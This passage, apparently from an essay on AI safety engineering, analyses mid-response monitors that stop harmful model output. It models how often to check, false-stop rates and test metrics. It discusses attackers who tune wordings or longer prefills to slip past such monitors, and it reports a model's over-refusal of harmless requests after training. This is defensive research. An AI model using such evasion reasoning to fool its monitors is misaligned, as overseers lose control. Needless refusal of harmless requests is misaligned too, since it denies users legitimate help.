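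AI agents can do things that are harder to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Zhang and colleagues suggest inserting an assistant header just before an agent acts, so a check can block the action, but they leave this for future work. Software could also have the agent work on a copy of the files and apply the changes only after a check. The check would then come right before the harmful step, as the successful cue did in Chung and Byrne's experiment.

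### How often should software check?

More frequent checks stop harm sooner but create more chances for a false alarm. Suppose that the software checks an answer every $n$ tokens and that harm starts at a random point between two checks. Each later check detects it with probability $d$. The model writes an average of $n/2$ harmful tokens before the first of these checks, and another $n$ each time a check misses. The average number of misses is $(1-d)/d$, so the expected number of harmful tokens is

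$$E = n\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1-d}{d}\right)$$

If each check also has a probability $f$ of wrongly flagging a harmless answer, the chance of stopping a harmless answer of 2,000 tokens is

$$P(\text{false stop}) = 1-(1-f)^{2000/n}$$

The table uses a detection rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the assumption that the checks are independent. In the last row, the software stops an answer only after two consecutive checks flag it.

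| Rule | Checks in 2,000 tokens | Harmful tokens written | Harmless answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 100 tokens, one flag | 20 | 61 | 2.0% |
| Every 25 tokens, one flag | 80 | 15 | 7.7% |
| Every 25 tokens, two flags in a row | 80 | 46 | 0.008% |

These false-stop rates matter because most answers are harmless. If one answer in 1,000 turned harmful, checking every 25 tokens and stopping at the first flag would stop about 77 harmless answers for each harmful one. Checking every 25 tokens but requiring two flags looks better on both measures than checking every 100 tokens, although it takes four times as many checks. Zhang and colleagues measured 25 milliseconds per check for their probe, so 80 checks would take two seconds of computing.

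Real checks are unlikely to be independent. A harmless answer about killing a Python process might trigger two flags in a row as easily as one, because the same words remain in the text. Misses can also cluster. If all the misses fell in the same tenth of harmful answers, the model would finish those answers no matter how often the software checked.

### What a test should report

A test of mid-response recovery should measure at least the detection delay, the number of harmful tokens released, the quality of the recovery and the rate of false stops. Suppose the bookshop's assistant starts to name the murderer after 60 tokens. A monitor flags this at token 75, and the answer stops at token 90. If the software has held back the last 20 tokens, the reader has seen only the first 70. The detection delay is 15 tokens, and the reader has seen 10 tokens of the spoiler.

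Testers should also report the delay between detection and stopping, because slow detection and slow stopping need different fixes. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests that this delay can be substantial. The researchers analysed 146 cases in which Llama-3.3-70B drifted off topic and then corrected itself. Features associated with self-correction were active throughout the off-topic text, but features associated with backtracking became more active only as the correction approached.

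Testers could use the labelling rule in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* to find where a written refusal begins. The rule marks the start of the first clause in which the model writes that it can't or won't do something. A statement that the request is illegal doesn't count by itself. The rule locates refusals consistently, but it misses recoveries in which the model changes direction without an explicit refusal.

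The position also doesn't show how good the recovery is. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, harmful text still followed in 52 of the 68 requests for which the model's initial refusal signal was between 0.6 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone therefore has to judge the rest of the answer, including whether it gives the reader any safe help.

A method can do well on the first three measures by refusing almost everything. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), a study of how models respond when software splits the same words into different tokens, reports that one model refused far more harmless requests after training on harmful examples alone. Its refusal rate rose from 3.0% to 46.5% on ordinary harmless instructions and from 6.5% to 61.4% on XSTest's harmless questions.

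### Slips are accidents, but attackers adapt

A serious objection to all five proposals is that research on slips deals with accidents. Norman compares human error to electrical noise, which engineers handle with codes that detect and correct it. Unlike noise, someone attacking a model can search for its weakest point by trying many wordings, keeping the ones that work and sharing them.

The 90% detection rate in the table would therefore not stay fixed. Suppose an attacker finds a disguise that lowers it to 10% per check. Even if the checks were independent, all 20 would miss a harmful 2,000-token answer about 12% of the time. After ten attempts, the attacker would have about a 73% chance of getting at least one complete answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar arms race, in which attackers respond to recovery training with longer prefills. Their probe did well against four existing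 automated attacks, but these were designed to get past a model's refusals rather than to fool the probe.

Some failures involve no attacker, and accident statistics apply reasonably well when the software picks an unlikely opening by chance. Removing a path also works against attackers who adapt, because no wording gets a prefill past a service that rejects all prefills, and they have to look for another route. Holleis tells designers to assume that people will make every possible error, which is close to how security engineers think about attacks.

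The objection is strongest against monitors, because an attacker can search for text the monitors miss. Testers should therefore measure detection against attackers who know about the monitor and can practise on it. Testers also need to learn from failures in real use. Norman recommends aviation's reporting system as a model. Pilots and others report errors to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. AI companies could pool reports of failed refusals in a similar way, but would have to restrict access to the details, since a public list would show attackers what works.
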